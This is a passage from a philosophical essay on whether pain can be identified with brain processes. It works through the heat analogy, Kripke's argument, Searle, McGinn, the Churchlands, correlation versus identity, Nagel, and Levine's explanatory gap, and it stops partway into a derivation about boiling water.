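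Churchland and Churchland develop this argument from precedent by pointing out that we detect heat, light and pitch directly with our senses, without being able to say how. So a property can be familiar from experience and still turn out to be something physical that nobody had suspected. They think the presumption in favour of reduction is even stronger for the mind than for heat, because we already know in general terms that evolution and the growth of each organism produce minds by organizing matter.

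An argument from past successes should also take account of failures, and the Churchlands describe two. In the nineteenth century, physicists expected to reduce electromagnetism to the mechanics of an all-pervading aether. Einstein's special theory of relativity ruled out such a medium, and electromagnetism became a fundamental theory in its own right. Others tried to explain starlight by mechanical or chemical energy, which could have kept the stars shining for only tens of millions of years, far less than the age of the Earth. Quantum physics later explained it. A physicalist can expect that pain, like starlight, needs a better physical theory, while property dualists expect it to have basic laws of its own, as electromagnetism does.

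The successful reductions still make it reasonable to expect a physical account of pain, provided that pain is like heat in the relevant respect. The main objection is that pain differs from heat in that respect.

### What happened to the feeling of heat

When the cook touches the stove, molecules are moving rapidly in the metal and the cook feels heat. The objection concerns how physicists dealt with that feeling:

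1. Physicists identified the heat of the stove with the motion of its molecules.
2. They did not identify the feeling of heat with that motion. They treated it as an effect that hot things have on people.
3. With pain, the feeling is what we want to reduce.
4. So if we treat the feeling as a mere effect of something else, we have not reduced the thing we set out to reduce.

Lipton (1998), in *Binding the Mind*, remarks that, for all he knows, the molecules in his brain move faster when he touches something very cold than when he touches something at body temperature. If they did, the physicists' account of heat would still be correct, because it isn't about what happens in anyone's brain. Lipton thinks the physicalist faces a dilemma. If we leave out the feeling of pain, we lose what we were trying to identify, but if we include it, we can't see how the identity could be true.

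This objection shows that heat is the wrong case to learn from, because the physicists who explained heat never identified a feeling with anything. Thermodynamics succeeded without explaining the feeling of heat, which raises the same problem as pain. The objection doesn't show that pain is more than a brain process.

### Kripke's argument

In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke (1980) uses the difference between heat and pain to argue that pain is probably not a brain process. Many identity theorists had said that pain merely happens to be C-fibre stimulation, much as the inventor of bifocals happened to be the first US Postmaster General. Both descriptions fit Benjamin Franklin, but someone else could have invented bifocals. Kripke replies that identities are contingent in this way only if at least one of the expressions could have applied to something else. "The inventor of bifocals" could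 have applied to someone else, but we use the name "Benjamin Franklin" for the same man even when we describe situations in which he invented nothing.

Kripke calls an expression of the second sort a rigid designator. If two rigid designators stand for the same thing, they stand for it in every possible situation, so the identity is necessary. It may still take scientists to discover it. Nobody could have worked out from the word "heat" that heat is molecular motion, but Kripke thinks that, since it is, it could not have been anything else. He takes "pain" and "C-fibre stimulation" to be rigid too. (He admits to knowing almost nothing about C-fibres, but they are only a placeholder.)

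The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. If pain is C-fibre stimulation, neither could possibly exist without the other.
2. It seems that each could exist without the other.
3. We should trust this impression unless we can explain it as an illusion.
4. We can't explain it in the way that we explain the similar illusion about heat, and no other explanation is in view.
5. So pain is probably not C-fibre stimulation.

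The fourth premise depends on the comparison with heat. It also seems that heat might not have been molecular motion, but according to Kripke, when we think we are imagining this, we are imagining something else. Suppose there were creatures who got our sensation of heat from some other phenomenon and felt nothing special near rapidly moving molecules. Their evidence would be like ours, and they might use the word "heat" for whatever caused the sensation in them, but that phenomenon would not be heat. This situation is possible, and we misdescribe it as one in which heat is not molecular motion.

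This explanation works because something can feel like heat without being heat, but Kripke argues that nothing can feel like pain without being pain. If we imagine creatures who feel exactly as the burned cook feels, but whose C-fibres are quiet, we have imagined creatures in pain. If we imagine creatures whose C-fibres are active but who feel no pain, we have imagined C-fibre stimulation without pain, rather than with unfelt pain. So we have not mistaken one possibility for another in either case.

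Kripke also explains the difference by imagining what God would have to do to create each phenomenon. To create heat, God only has to set molecules moving. For the motion to *feel* hot, God must also create beings with the right sensations, but the heat exists without them. To create C-fibre stimulation, God only has to create creatures with suitable nerves and stimulate those nerves. It seems that God would then have to do something more to make the creatures feel the stimulation as pain, rather than as a tickle or not at all. If God does have to do something more, the pain and the stimulation are distinct.

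Kripke concentrates on kinds of mental state, but he suspects that token identity faces much the same problem. If the cook's pain at noon is a particular event in the cook's brain, that event could not have occurred without being that pain. Yet it seems the brain could have been in exactly that state without any pain.

### Could "pain" work like "heat"?

One reply is that "pain" isn't rigid. Lewis's theory implies this, because he defines pain as whatever state plays a certain causal role, and a different state might have played it. Polák (2022) reports in *Heat and Pain Identity Statements and the Imaginability Argument* that Lewis holds that pain can be identical to a particular brain state in our world even though the word could have picked out another state. On this view, we can imagine C-fibre stimulation without pain by imagining that the stimulation has different causes and effects.

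Kripke had considered theories of this sort and found them "self-evidently absurd". They imply that the state that is now the cook's pain could have existed without being a pain, or even a mental state. Franklin could have existed without being an inventor, but it is much harder to believe that a pain could have existed without hurting. Lewis can accept this consequence if the functional definition of pain is correct. But his reply depends on that definition, and a critic who thinks it omits how pain feels will not accept it.

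Polák proposes a different repair. He argues that the contrast between heat and pain comes from a convention about words. We use "heat" for a physical phenomenon and "pain" for a feeling, so of course the two identity statements look different. To treat them alike, we should distinguish three things in each case:

| | Heat | Pain |
|---|---|---|
| **In the world or the body** | Molecular motion | Damage to the body |
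| **In experience** | The feeling of heat | The feeling of pain |
| **In the brain** | The neural activity that goes with feeling heat | The neural activity that goes with feeling pain |

If we use "pain" for the bodily damage, we can identify pain by a feeling it happens to cause, just as we identify heat. Polák supports this with surveys by Kevin Reuter and Justin Sytsma, which suggest that many non-philosophers think of pains as states of the body and allow that a pain can go unfelt. On this view, an injured soldier might have a pain that he doesn't notice until the fighting is over.

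The surveys may well describe ordinary usage correctly, but physicalists need to identify the feeling of pain with neural activity (the second and third rows of the table). Identifying heat with molecular motion doesn't connect anything in those two rows. Polák's distinction makes the words for heat and pain match, but it doesn't reduce either feeling, and a critic can restate Kripke's argument by replacing "pain" with "the feeling of pain".

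Polák also argues from neuroscience that Kripke's imagined case can't occur. In perception experiments, brain activity differs depending on whether a stimulus reaches consciousness, so we have no reason to think that the same neural state could occur with pain on one occasion and without it on another. This is good evidence that experience doesn't in fact vary while the brain state stays the same, but most property dualists expect that too. Kripke's premise is about what is possible at all, and Polák acknowledges that its defenders will reject his evidence as irrelevant.

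### Searle's view that irreducibility is trivial

John Searle agrees with Kripke that we can't reduce pain the way physicists reduced heat, but thinks that very little follows from this. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, he separates causal from ontological reduction. A causal reduction explains a thing's existence and causal powers entirely by the causal powers of something else. An ontological reduction shows that the thing consists in nothing but something else. Searle believes that consciousness is causally but not ontologically reducible to brain processes.

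In *How to study consciousness scientifically*, Searle (1998) argues that in the rest of science, a causal reduction usually leads to an ontological one because scientists change a definition. He gives the example of measles. We can define measles by its symptoms and say that a virus causes it, or define it as the presence of the virus and say that it causes the symptoms. The facts about the patient are the same either way. Similarly, once physicists knew what causes the sensation of heat, they could define heat as that cause and drop the sensation from the definition.

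We could likewise define "pain" as the neural activity that causes painful sensations, and pain would then be neural activity by definition. But the cook's hand would still hurt, and we would need a new word for the hurting. We wanted the word "pain" for the sensation, so the new definition would defeat the word's purpose. With consciousness, Searle writes, "the appearance is the reality", so a definition cannot leave out the appearance and keep the reality.

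Searle concludes from this that consciousness is irreducible only because of our "definitional practices". In his view, a physical process causes an experience in both cases, but we define heat by its causes and pain by how it feels because those are what interest us. He allows that a future intellectual revolution might bring a new conception of reduction under which consciousness would be reducible.

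The part about definitions seems to explain why "heat is molecular motion" is easier to accept than "pain is neural activity", but it doesn't settle whether the experience is anything more than the activity. Sosa (2001), in *Slouching Towards Dualism*, notes that we can redefine the word "consciousness" but not consciousness itself. Searle himself gives a reason for irreducibility that doesn't depend on definitions. He says that the first-person features of a pain differ from the third-person features of neurons, and insists that this is a point about what exists, not about how we know it. If he is right about that, the irreducibility is not trivial.

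Sosa also doubts that scientists had to redefine heat to exclude the feeling of it. Perhaps people always thought of heat as whatever normally causes that feeling, and physicists found out what the cause was. Digestion is a clearer example, because nobody ever supposed that how it feels to digest a meal is part of digestion. Physiologists could therefore explain digestion without redefining it, whatever their interests were. If experience is the only case in which a reduction always has to exclude something, a dualist will take that as a sign that experience is different.

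*Searle on consciousness and dualism* argues that Searle's claim that the irreducibility of consciousness is trivial depends on his unusual use of "reduction", which turns the question into one about whether to redefine a word. The paper also argues that Searle is a reductionist in the ordinary sense, because he treats mental states as large-scale properties of neurons, so his theory can't accommodate the subjective character he wants to preserve.

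### Whether Searle is a property dualist

Other critics think that Searle is a dualist without admitting it. Prata (2023), in *Irredutibilidade ontológica da consciência e dualismo de propriedades no naturalismo biológico*, attributes four claims to Searle: consciousness is ontologically irreducible to brain processes, it is caused by them, it is realized in the brain, and it has effects of its own. The first claim sounds like dualism, while the next two sound like physicalism. Prata argues that the position is dualist overall, because Searle bases the first claim on a difference between subjective and objective ways of existing. Prata lists several other philosophers who read Searle this way, including Stephen Stich and David Chalmers.

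Searle's view also seems to make it hard for pain to cause anything. *John Searle's Naturalism as a Hybrid* lists three positions that he tries to combine: conscious states are ontologically irreducible to the physical, the physical world is causally closed, and conscious states affect the physical world. Almost all other philosophers of mind think that at least one of these is false. Kim's argument about the wince applies here too, since an irreducible pain appears to have nothing left to cause. Searle would reply that a conscious state has no causal powers apart from those of the neurons, just as a solid piston has none apart from those of its molecules. This is plausible for the piston because its solidity isn't something extra that the molecules produce. Searle can say the same about pain only if he gives up some of the distinction he draws between pain and neural activity.

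Searle has replied to the charge of dualism in a passage quoted in Psybertron's *Searle on Dualism*. He says that a property dualist treats the mental and the physical as mutually exclusive, and infers from the irreducibility of mental states that they are something over and above the brain. Searle rejects both steps and says that a feature can be both subjective and physical.

Searle is right that "mental" doesn't have to mean "not physical". But Sosa asks why Searle calls an irreducibly subjective feature physical. If it is only because a brain has the feature, property dualists can agree that it does, and the dispute is about what to call it. If Searle means something stronger, he needs to explain how the feature relates to the firing of neurons, beyond being an effect of it.

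### Solidity as a better comparison

Searle's preferred model for that relation is solidity. He says that the vibration of a table's molecules in a lattice causes its solidity, which is a feature of the table as a whole. The cause and effect are simultaneous, unlike a shot and the death that follows it. Nobody who learns how tables resist pressure concludes that their solidity is something non-physical. In Searle's view, neurons cause consciousness in the same way.

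Paul Churchland objected to this in his 1994 review of Searle's book for the London Review of Books. He argues that in every example of this kind that scientists have found, the small-scale process *makes up* the large-scale feature. Removing energy from water causes it to freeze, but the solidity of the ice consists in the stable bonds between its molecules. He compares Searle's mistake to one in a microwave cookbook, which explained that vibrating molecules create friction, which creates heat, which cooks the food. This explanation misses that the motion of the molecules is the heat. If consciousness is to the brain as solidity is to molecules, Churchland has the stronger argument, and neural activity makes up the pain.

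Lipton attacks the comparison differently. Solid things have a characteristic feel, the resistance we notice when we press on them. Lipton argues that we can accept that solidity is vibration in a lattice only because we have left out that feel, just as we did with heat. Choosing a case with no feel to leave out, such as light too far outside the visible range for anyone to see, would not help, because we would still not have learned how a feeling could be a physical process.

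Lipton's objection seems decisive against using solidity as a model for how pain feels, though solidity is a good model for what pain does. We count things as solid largely because they hold their shape and keep other things out, and physicists can explain why a lattice does this. Physiologists may likewise explain why the cook winces and avoids the stove. But Searle brought in solidity to make sense of the subjective side of pain, where the comparison doesn't help.

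### McGinn against the idea of reduction

In *The Futility of Reduction*, Colin McGinn goes further and denies that scientists have ever reduced anything in the philosophers' sense. He points out that to reduce is to make smaller or fewer. Scientists do sometimes shorten the list of things they believe in, as when they gave up the planet Vulcan and the vital spirits that were supposed to animate living things. McGinn calls this elimination. In other cases, they discover that one thing is another. Hesperus, the evening star, turned out to be Phosphorus, the morning star, but it would be odd to say that astronomers reduced Hesperus to Phosphorus. McGinn thinks that heat is identical to molecular motion in the same way, and that there is no third option besides identifying a thing with something and eliminating it. He sets aside the reduction of one theory to another, to which he has no objection.

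So far this is mostly about a word, which an identity theorist could stop using. McGinn's more interesting claim is about how things seem. He thinks that heat doesn't seem to be molecular motion, but doesn't seem *not* to be molecular motion either, so we can accept the discovery without giving up anything we believed about heat. Pain, however, does seem not to be C-fibre stimulation. If it turned out to be, we would have to deny part of what we took pain to be, as if we were eliminating it, while insisting that it still existed. McGinn doubts that this combination makes sense. He allows that the mind might still be the brain under some description, but this would be a different kind of truth from any in present science.

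This contrast exaggerates the historical difference. Many scientists once thought that heat was a fluid, caloric, rather than motion. They changed their minds about what heat is without concluding that there is no heat. McGinn could reply that caloric was a theory, which better evidence could overturn, while the impression that pain isn't neural activity comes from pain itself. But it isn't obvious that the impression comes from pain itself. The cook learns nothing about neurons from feeling a burn, and the impression may come partly from how we picture neurons.

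### Failures of imagination

Churchland's review also answers the objection that reductions leave out feelings. The physics of heat doesn't explain how heat feels, but it also doesn't explain how heat affects Peru's national income or the cholesterol in bluebird eggs, and nobody concludes that these effects are nonphysical. Each needs a further theory. For feelings, that would be a theory of the brain, which scientists have only begun to construct.

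This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that feelings must be nonphysical because physicists set them aside. However, it weakens the argument from precedent. If we still need a theory of the brain to explain the feeling of heat, then the reduction of heat is not an example of scientists explaining a feeling.

Churchland also accuses Searle of a fallacy. John may know that aspirin is a painkiller without knowing that acetylsalicylic acid is one, even though aspirin is acetylsalicylic acid. Similarly, John may know his pains by introspection but not his brain states, even if the pains are brain states. The example shows that two ways of knowing don't require two things to be known. Searle says that he isn't arguing from ways of knowing. Churchland replies that Searle is then assuming what he has to prove, that the features we notice in introspection are not features of the brain. In a letter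 to the paper, William Dowling defends Searle by saying that the issue is John's sensation of heat, not heat. Dowling is right about the issue, but this doesn't answer the charge that Searle assumed his conclusion.

Churchland and Churchland make a more general reply to critics who can't imagine how activity in neurons could be a felt pain. Before Maxwell, nobody would have imagined that a theory about charged pith balls and compass needles could explain light. Nor would it have seemed plausible that the mechanics of billiard balls could account for heat, or that the pitch of a note is a frequency. Successful reductions are complicated and often surprising, so we shouldn't expect to picture one in advance. It is an argument from ignorance to say that something can't be true because we can't imagine how it could be.

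They also think sensory science helps the imagination more than critics admit. On the account they describe, the tongue has four kinds of taste receptor, and we can represent any taste by four firing rates. Similar tastes then have similar sets of rates. Colour sensations may fit into a three-dimensional space, and losing one dimension would produce a familiar form of colour blindness. These accounts do explain how experiences resemble and differ from one another, but not the intrinsic feel that Kim thought irreducible. A map of tastes could correctly place lemon closer to vinegar than to honey even if we had no idea why any of them tastes of anything.

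### The premise that carries the weight

The Churchlands' point about imagination also bears on Kripke's argument. He starts from something we seem able to imagine, C-fibre stimulation without pain, rather than from something we can't imagine. Ignorance could explain this apparent ability too. Someone who knows little chemistry may find it easy to imagine water without H2O.

Few physicalists need to dispute Kripke's claim that the identity would be necessary. Polger and Shapiro accept that identities between mind and brain are necessary truths that we have to discover. It also seems safe to say that whatever feels like pain is pain, at least if "pain" means the feeling. The premise most open to dispute is therefore that we should trust the apparent possibility if we can't explain it as we did for heat.

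Polák describes two ways of resisting that premise. Polger argues that the identity looks contingent because we don't yet know what would count as the same state described in mental and in neural terms. Scott Soames argues that our evidence doesn't rule out that pain is something other than C-fibre stimulation, but that this doesn't establish a possible situation in which one occurs without the other. Neither reply needs something that feels like pain without being pain, so both avoid the comparison Kripke relies on.

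Lipton thinks more science won't help, because the connection between brain and experience still seems contingent whatever physical facts we imagine adding. The Churchlands would answer that we can't imagine the relevant facts until we have the theory. Neither side can settle this now. But the Churchlands' appeal to our ignorance would be more convincing if neuroscientists' discoveries about pain so far had made it even slightly harder to imagine the same brain activity without the feeling, and it is not clear that they have.

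Kripke wrote that the failure of the usual replies is "no proof that no moves are available", so an identity theorist can still hold that pain is a brain process. The history of heat and light gives some reason to distrust our sense of what is possible, but in neither case did a feeling turn out to be a physical process. Identity theorists need other evidence that pain is a brain process, and they need to explain why it seems so easy to imagine the brain process without the pain.

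## From correlation to identity

Suppose neuroscientists find, for every kind of experience, a kind of brain activity that occurs when and only when the experience does. Identity theorists would conclude that the experience *is* the activity. But identity is only one way to explain a correlation. Lipton lists four:

- Coincidence: two things happen to go together, which becomes less likely the more cases we observe.
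- Common cause: a flash of light goes with thunder because an electrical discharge in the clouds produces both.
- Causation: the discharge goes with thunder because it produces the thunder.
- Identity: water is present wherever H2O is because water is H2O.

People can usually tell causation, a common cause and identity apart, sometimes by simple methods. To separate causation from a common cause, we can change one thing and see whether the other changes. Barometer readings correlate with the weather that follows, but moving the needle by hand doesn't bring rain, so the readings don't cause the weather. To separate causation from identity, we can look for a difference between the two things. If A is B, everything true of A is true of B, so things in different places at the same time can't be identical.

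### Where the tests stop

Intervention can partly test how brain activity relates to experience. When experimenters stimulated the motion area of patients' brains, the patients reported movement that wasn't there. This is strong evidence against coincidence, and also against a common cause, since the experimenters decided when to switch on the current. But the experiment can't show whether the brain activity causes the experience or is identical to it, since the current would have the same effect either way.

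We therefore need to find a difference, and one candidate is location. The burned cook feels pain in the hand, while the neurons fire in the cortex. Smart considered a similar objection, that an after-image isn't in physical space but a brain process is. He replied that the identity theory identifies the brain process with the experience of having an after-image, not with the after-image. Likewise, it identifies the cortical activity with the cook's feeling a pain in the hand, and that feeling need not be in the hand. This is a fair reply, but it means we can't test the theory by comparing locations, because we can locate an experience only by finding the brain activity it depends on. Timing is no easier to compare, because researchers date experiences by people's reports or by brain recordings, and have to assume how these relate to the experience.

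Lipton mentions other apparent differences. For example, the cook seems to be the only person with direct access to the pain, whereas nothing physical is directly accessible to just one person. A dualist will count this as a difference between two things, while a physicalist will say that there is one thing, which the cook knows about in a special way. The usual test can't settle who is right.

Lipton, who doesn't infer that physicalism is false, proposes that scientists look for the causes of experiences and leave the question of identity to philosophers, who "make their business out of the insoluble". Causes are easier to establish than identities because they don't have to resemble their effects. Flicking a switch can start almost anything, and it can be the cause even if it might have failed to do so.

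A causal explanation can also be useful when it is very incomplete. Paresis, a disease of the brain, develops only in people with untreated syphilis, but most of them never get it. Smith's syphilis explains why he has paresis and Jones, who never had syphilis, does not, but it doesn't explain why Smith has paresis and Doe, who also had syphilis, does not. Similarly, Lipton thinks neuroscientists may be able to explain why an animal has one experience rather than another, even if they can't explain why it isn't an unconscious robot.

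This division of labour works well for events that come before the experience. Whatever pain is, the burn and the signals in the spinal cord are among its causes. The division works less well for the brain activity that accompanies the pain. If the pain is that activity, the activity doesn't cause the pain, because nothing causes itself. On Lipton's understanding of causes, a scientist who says that cortical activity causes pain has therefore already denied that the two are identical.

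### Smart's appeal to simplicity

Place had treated the identity theory as an ordinary scientific hypothesis. Smart thought this was right if the rival theory is that sensations are processes in the heart or liver, which physiologists can rule out, but wrong if the rival is epiphenomenalism, which no experiment could rule out. He compared epiphenomenalism to the view of Philip Gosse, a nineteenth-century naturalist who believed that God created the Earth about 4000 BC, complete with fossils and eroded rocks. No evidence could refute this view, but geologists reject it because it leaves them with millions of inexplicable facts, such as the shapes of pterodactyl bones.

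Smart thought that the dualist's many unexplained laws are a similar problem, and that they would also be very odd. He expected physicists to discover new basic laws, but about simple things such as particles. A basic law that connected pain to a pattern of activity in billions of neurons would be unlike any known to science. Smart called sensations that depend on such laws "nomological danglers", a term he borrowed from the philosopher Herbert Feigl.

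Dualists can reply that the basic laws might be few and general. Chalmers has suggested that they concern information, in which case they wouldn't be about neurons. Nobody has worked out such laws in detail, but identity theorists don't have a complete list of identities either.

The comparison with Gosse is also too favourable to the identity theory. Geologists could explain the pterodactyl's bones by its evolution, but identity theorists can't explain why one pattern of neural firing is pain and another is an itch. If there are a thousand kinds of experience, the identity theorist needs a thousand identities where the dualist needs a thousand laws. The identity theory is simpler only if an identity, unlike a law, doesn't count as an unexplained fact. Smart's appeal to simplicity also assumed that there are no good philosophical arguments for dualism.

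### Whether identities need explaining

Many physicalists hold that identities don't need explaining. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2019) illustrates the idea with Superman and Clark Kent. If they are the same person, it is no mystery that Superman appears when and only when Clark does. Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker imagine two groups of future historians, one studying Mark Twain and the other Samuel Clemens, who compare notes and are amazed that the same things happened to both men. Once they learn that Twain was Clemens, they have no coincidence left to explain, and it would make no sense to ask why Twain was Clemens. David Papineau applies this to experience. If pain is a certain neural state, we can ask for evidence that it is, or why the two seem distinct, but not why the state comes with pain.

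Some philosophers use the correlations between experiences and physical states to argue for the identity theory. Eronen (2014), in *Hypothetical Identities*, attributes this argument to Brian McLaughlin and Jared Bates, among others. They start from the premise that each kind of experience occurs when and only when a certain physical state does. They argue that identity would explain this better than any other view does, since property dualists simply accept the correlations as basic. They conclude that we should believe that experiences are physical states.

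Kim objected that identities don't explain correlations. In Kim's view, scientists explain a correlation by finding a common cause or a single process underlying both things, not by declaring them identical. Suppose pain occurs when and only when neural state N does. If pain is N, we can replace "pain" with "N", and the correlation becomes the trivial statement that N occurs when and only when N does. This doesn't seem to explain why the correlation holds. *Identités psychophysiques et inférence à la meilleure explication* (2013) presents the problem as a dilemma: either the correlations are trivial, so there is nothing to explain, or the identities are brute facts, like the dualist's laws.

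Identity theorists can agree with Kim that an identity doesn't explain why mental states correlate with brain states, and say that it removes the question instead. But it removes the question only once we accept the identity, so I think this can't be our main reason for accepting it. Someone could just as easily remove the question of why the tides follow the moon by claiming that the tides are the moon. Historians are in a better position to identify Twain with Clemens, because they can check whether the two had the same birthplace, handwriting and face.

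Brandon Towl argues that relations other than identity could explain correlations such as the one between feelings of thirst and activity in the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain. Even a perfect correlation between properties doesn't show that they are identical. Eronen points out that an organism has a heart if and only if it has a circulatory system, but having one is not the same property as having the other.

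The 2013 paper suggests starting from the effects of experience instead. Kim worried that a nonphysical feeling would compete with a physical cause. If the pain is part of the brain activity that makes the cook wince, it can cause the wince without that competition. This seems a better argument than the one from correlations, because the dualist's laws don't explain how pain could have effects. An epiphenomenalist can reject this argument by denying that pain makes anyone wince, but that is hard to believe.

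### Assuming an identity in order to test it

Another defence of identity draws on how scientists use identities. In *Explanatory Pluralism and Heuristic Identity Theory*, McCauley and Bechtel (2001) build on earlier work by William Wimsatt to argue that scientists propose that two things are one without waiting for perfect correlations. They assume an identity early, while their descriptions of the two things still differ, because it helps them decide what to look for. If A is B, whatever one group of researchers learns about A should also be true of B.

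McCauley and Bechtel illustrate this with the search for the brain's visual centre. In the late nineteenth century, most researchers placed it in the occipital lobe, at the back of the brain, but David Ferrier argued for a region further forward. Bullet wounds from the Russo-Japanese War helped settle the matter, because they blinded some soldiers in only part of the visual field. By comparing each soldier's wound with the part he couldn't see, a researcher named Inouye mapped the visual field onto the occipital lobe.

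If this region was the visual centre, its cells should do what seeing requires. In work published from 1962 onwards, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells there. Spots of light had little effect, but Hubel and Wiesel discovered by accident that a bar of light made a cell fire. The cells responded to the orientation of lines, and detecting orientation is only a small part of vision. The original identity claim was therefore wrong, but it led researchers to look for the rest of vision in other regions. Semir Zeki found cells that responded to wavelength in area V4 and cells that responded to the direction of motion in area MT. By 1994 researchers had identified more than thirty visual areas.

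In 1982, Leslie Ungerleider and Mortimer Mishkin proposed that these areas form two main pathways, one for identifying objects and one for locating them. The psychologist Ulric Neisser then used this division in a new theory of perception. The assumption that visual processes are brain processes was therefore productive in both neuroscience and psychology, even though many of the specific identities needed correcting.

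McCauley and Bechtel apply the same reasoning to consciousness. Chalmers complains that neuroscientists don't explain why brain processes give rise to experience. McCauley and Bechtel reply that the processes do so "because they are the experience". They accept that no single observation could support this identity over the matching correlation, but they think scientists justify an identity by the success of the research it leads to.

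This is a good account of why scientists propose identities, but the examples are mostly about what the visual system does. A property dualist can accept that detecting motion is a brain process. They can also predict that damage to V4 will disturb a person's experience of colour, because a law connecting V4 to colour experience would lead to the same prediction as an identity would.

Eronen shares this doubt about extending the approach to experience and explains it with another case from vision research. In 1969, Horace Barlow and William Levick described rare cells in the cat's retina that responded sluggishly to light, and more strongly to brighter light. Researchers later found rare retinal cells that contain the pigment melanopsin and respond in the same way. The two groups are very probably the same cells. The evidence is that they share these properties, not merely that they occur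 together, and researchers can test the idea by checking whether each group has the other's remaining properties. Maxwell similarly identified light with electromagnetic waves because his calculations gave them the same speed. To identify pain with neural state N in this way, we would need to know what shared properties to look for, apart from when and where they occur.

### What the "is" asserts

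Thomas Nagel raised a different problem in 1974, which would remain even if the evidence for identity were good. When someone tells us that X is Y, we usually have some idea of how the two terms could refer to the same thing. For example, we can understand how "the Morning Star" and "the Evening Star" both refer to Venus by thinking about where the planet is at different times. But many people who have heard that matter is energy don't know enough physics to understand what would make this true, even though they know what "is" means. Nagel thought we are in the same position with the claim that an experience is a brain process.

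Nagel at first allowed that we could have evidence for something we don't understand. Suppose someone who has never heard of metamorphosis locks a caterpillar in a sterile safe and finds a butterfly there weeks later. This person has good reason to believe that the butterfly was once the caterpillar, but no idea how. In a later lecture, *Conceiving the Impossible and the Mind-Body Problem* (Nagel, 1998), he was stricter, saying of the identity of mental and physical events that "we really shouldn't believe it unless we can understand it". The earlier view seems more reasonable, because the owner of the safe would be right about the butterfly.

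Nagel nevertheless believes that experience and brain activity are necessarily connected, and has tried to describe what would make the connection intelligible. *The Psychophysical Nexus* (Nagel, 2002) uses the example of a fire in a small airtight space. People knew long before modern chemistry that such a fire soon goes out, but nothing in their concepts of fire and air implied that it had to. Chemists then discovered that fire is rapid oxidation, which uses up the oxygen in the air. With these concepts, we can see that the fire couldn't have kept burning.

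Nagel thinks we need a comparable new concept for the mind, one that implies both the experience and the brain activity. The concept would have to belong to a theory that explained both. Simply defining a state as "both mental and physical" would leave open whether either could exist without the other. Nagel doesn't consider property dualism a substitute, since it only gives "a name to a mystery".

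In a 2023 lecture, Nagel suggested looking for the central state where the causes of pain end and its effects begin. That state might have a felt side and a physical side, neither of which could exist without the other. But he said we would have reason to believe this only if scientists couldn't explain behaviour equally well in purely physical terms. If they can, property dualism is just as likely to be true.

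That condition will be hard to meet, since neuroscientists have so far explained movements such as the cook's wince without mentioning a felt side. Lewis used the same expectation, that physical science can explain every physical event, to argue that pain is a neural state. He and Nagel reach different conclusions because only Lewis defines pain by its effects. Even if Nagel's search succeeded, it would not reduce experience to the brain as physicalists conceive of it, because the physical description of the state would be incomplete.

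### Matching the structure of experience

Eronen objected that pain and brain activity don't seem to share enough properties. Researchers who study "quality spaces" may be able to find more shared properties. They ask people how similar various experiences are, and use the answers to build a map on which similar experiences are close together. They can then look for a matching map of brain activity.

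Suppose someone rates the difference between red and orange as 1, between orange and yellow as 1, and between red and yellow as 2. If the distances between the corresponding patterns of firing are 3, 3 and 6, the two maps have the same shape. A match with only three colours is weak evidence, because the maps would match just as well if we swapped red and yellow. But with 93 colours there are 93 × 92 ÷ 2, or 4,278, pairs to compare, and a close match would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

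Kawakita and colleagues (2025) collected similarity judgements for 93 colours. A computer could align the resulting maps from different groups of people with typical colour vision by shape alone, without colour labels, but could not align them with the maps of people with atypical colour vision. The study compared people with each other and did not compare their experiences with their brains. *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* (Hendren, Grasso and colleagues, 2026) describes linking such maps to structures in the brain as a further, more ambitious goal. It also cautions that a match is necessary for two experiences to be the same but isn't direct evidence that they are.

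The caution applies at least as much to an experience and a brain process. A good street map has the same structure as a city without being the city. Maxwell found that light and electromagnetic waves have the same speed, in the same sense of "speed", whereas in the colour example one distance is a difference in how things look and the other is a difference in firing rates. A close structural match would still make the identity more credible than a bare correlation does, and would help researchers decide which brain process to identify with the experience. It would also let identity theorists replace many separate identities with one general principle. But a dualist could also replace many separate laws with one, that experiences resemble each other to the degree that the brain states do.

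Supporters of integrated information theory think they can do better by starting from experience. Hendren and colleagues agree that if we start from the brain and then look for something in experience to pair with it, the match will always feel like a "brute identity". They instead use introspection to look for features that every experience has, such as existing for itself and being made up of parts with relations between them. They then translate each feature into a requirement on the causes and effects within a physical system, and derive a causal structure from these requirements. Each part and relation in this structure is supposed to correspond to one in the experience. Their central conjecture is that the structure accounts for the experience completely, including how it feels.

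Starting from experience makes the pairing less arbitrary, because it gives a reason to look for one kind of physical structure rather than another. But the requirements specify what a system must be like if it has an experience. They don't show that any system with the right causal structure must have one, which is what Nagel wanted a new concept to make clear. The 2025 adversarial test didn't address this either, since it concerned where and when brain activity occurs.

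The conjecture also has the least support in the cases that most worry philosophers. Hendren and colleagues report progress in analysing the experience of space, which people can partly break down by introspection. They acknowledge that the redness of red is much harder to break down, and hope that similarity ratings will help. But the two people in Kim's example, who see tomatoes and lettuce differently, could give the same ratings.

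## Whether the physical facts must entail the facts of experience

Even if a pain is a certain brain process, we may be unable to see why that process hurts. In *Materialism and Qualia*, Levine (1983) named this problem the explanatory gap and contrasted pain with heat. We think of heat as whatever makes mercury expand in a thermometer, makes some gases rise, and so on. Once physicists had shown how moving molecules do these things, only the sensation of warmth was left to explain. C-fibre firing might likewise explain why people avoid things that injure them. But Levine could find nothing about the firing that made it a better fit for the feeling of pain than for some other feeling.

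Some facts may have no explanation. As far as Levine knew, physicists could not derive the gravitational constant from anything more basic, and this didn't trouble him. But the gravitational constant belongs to basic physics, whereas experiences occur only in highly organized things such as brains. Levine thought that if physicalism is true, there should be no unexplainable facts at that level of organization.

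The gap also makes it hard to know which identities are true. Suppose we meet aliens who behave just as we do when injured, but who have hydraulic nervous systems in which valves open where our C-fibres would fire. The aliens feel no pain if pain is C-fibre firing, but they do if pain is either C-fibre firing or the opening of those valves. Levine could think of no evidence that would decide between these two identities, because we don't know what about C-fibre firing makes it hurt.

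### Why water boils at 100 °C

Ten years later, Levine's *On Leaving Out What It's Like* used a more detailed example, the boiling of water. Water in a pan evaporates when some of the fastest molecules near the surface overcome the attraction of their neighbours and escape into the air. As the water gets hotter, the pressure of its vapour rises. When this equals the air pressure, large bubbles form in the liquid and burst at the surface, and the water boils. The same account explains why water boils at only about 90 °C at 3,000 metres, where the air pressure is about 30% lower than at sea level.

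Levine claims that if we filled in the details, we could not conceive of H2O failing to boil at 100 °C at sea level, as long as the rest of chemistry stayed the same. Seeger, in *The Reductive Explanation of Boiling Water in Levine's Explanatory Gap Argument*, writes out the derivation behind this claim. In a slightly adapted form, it is:

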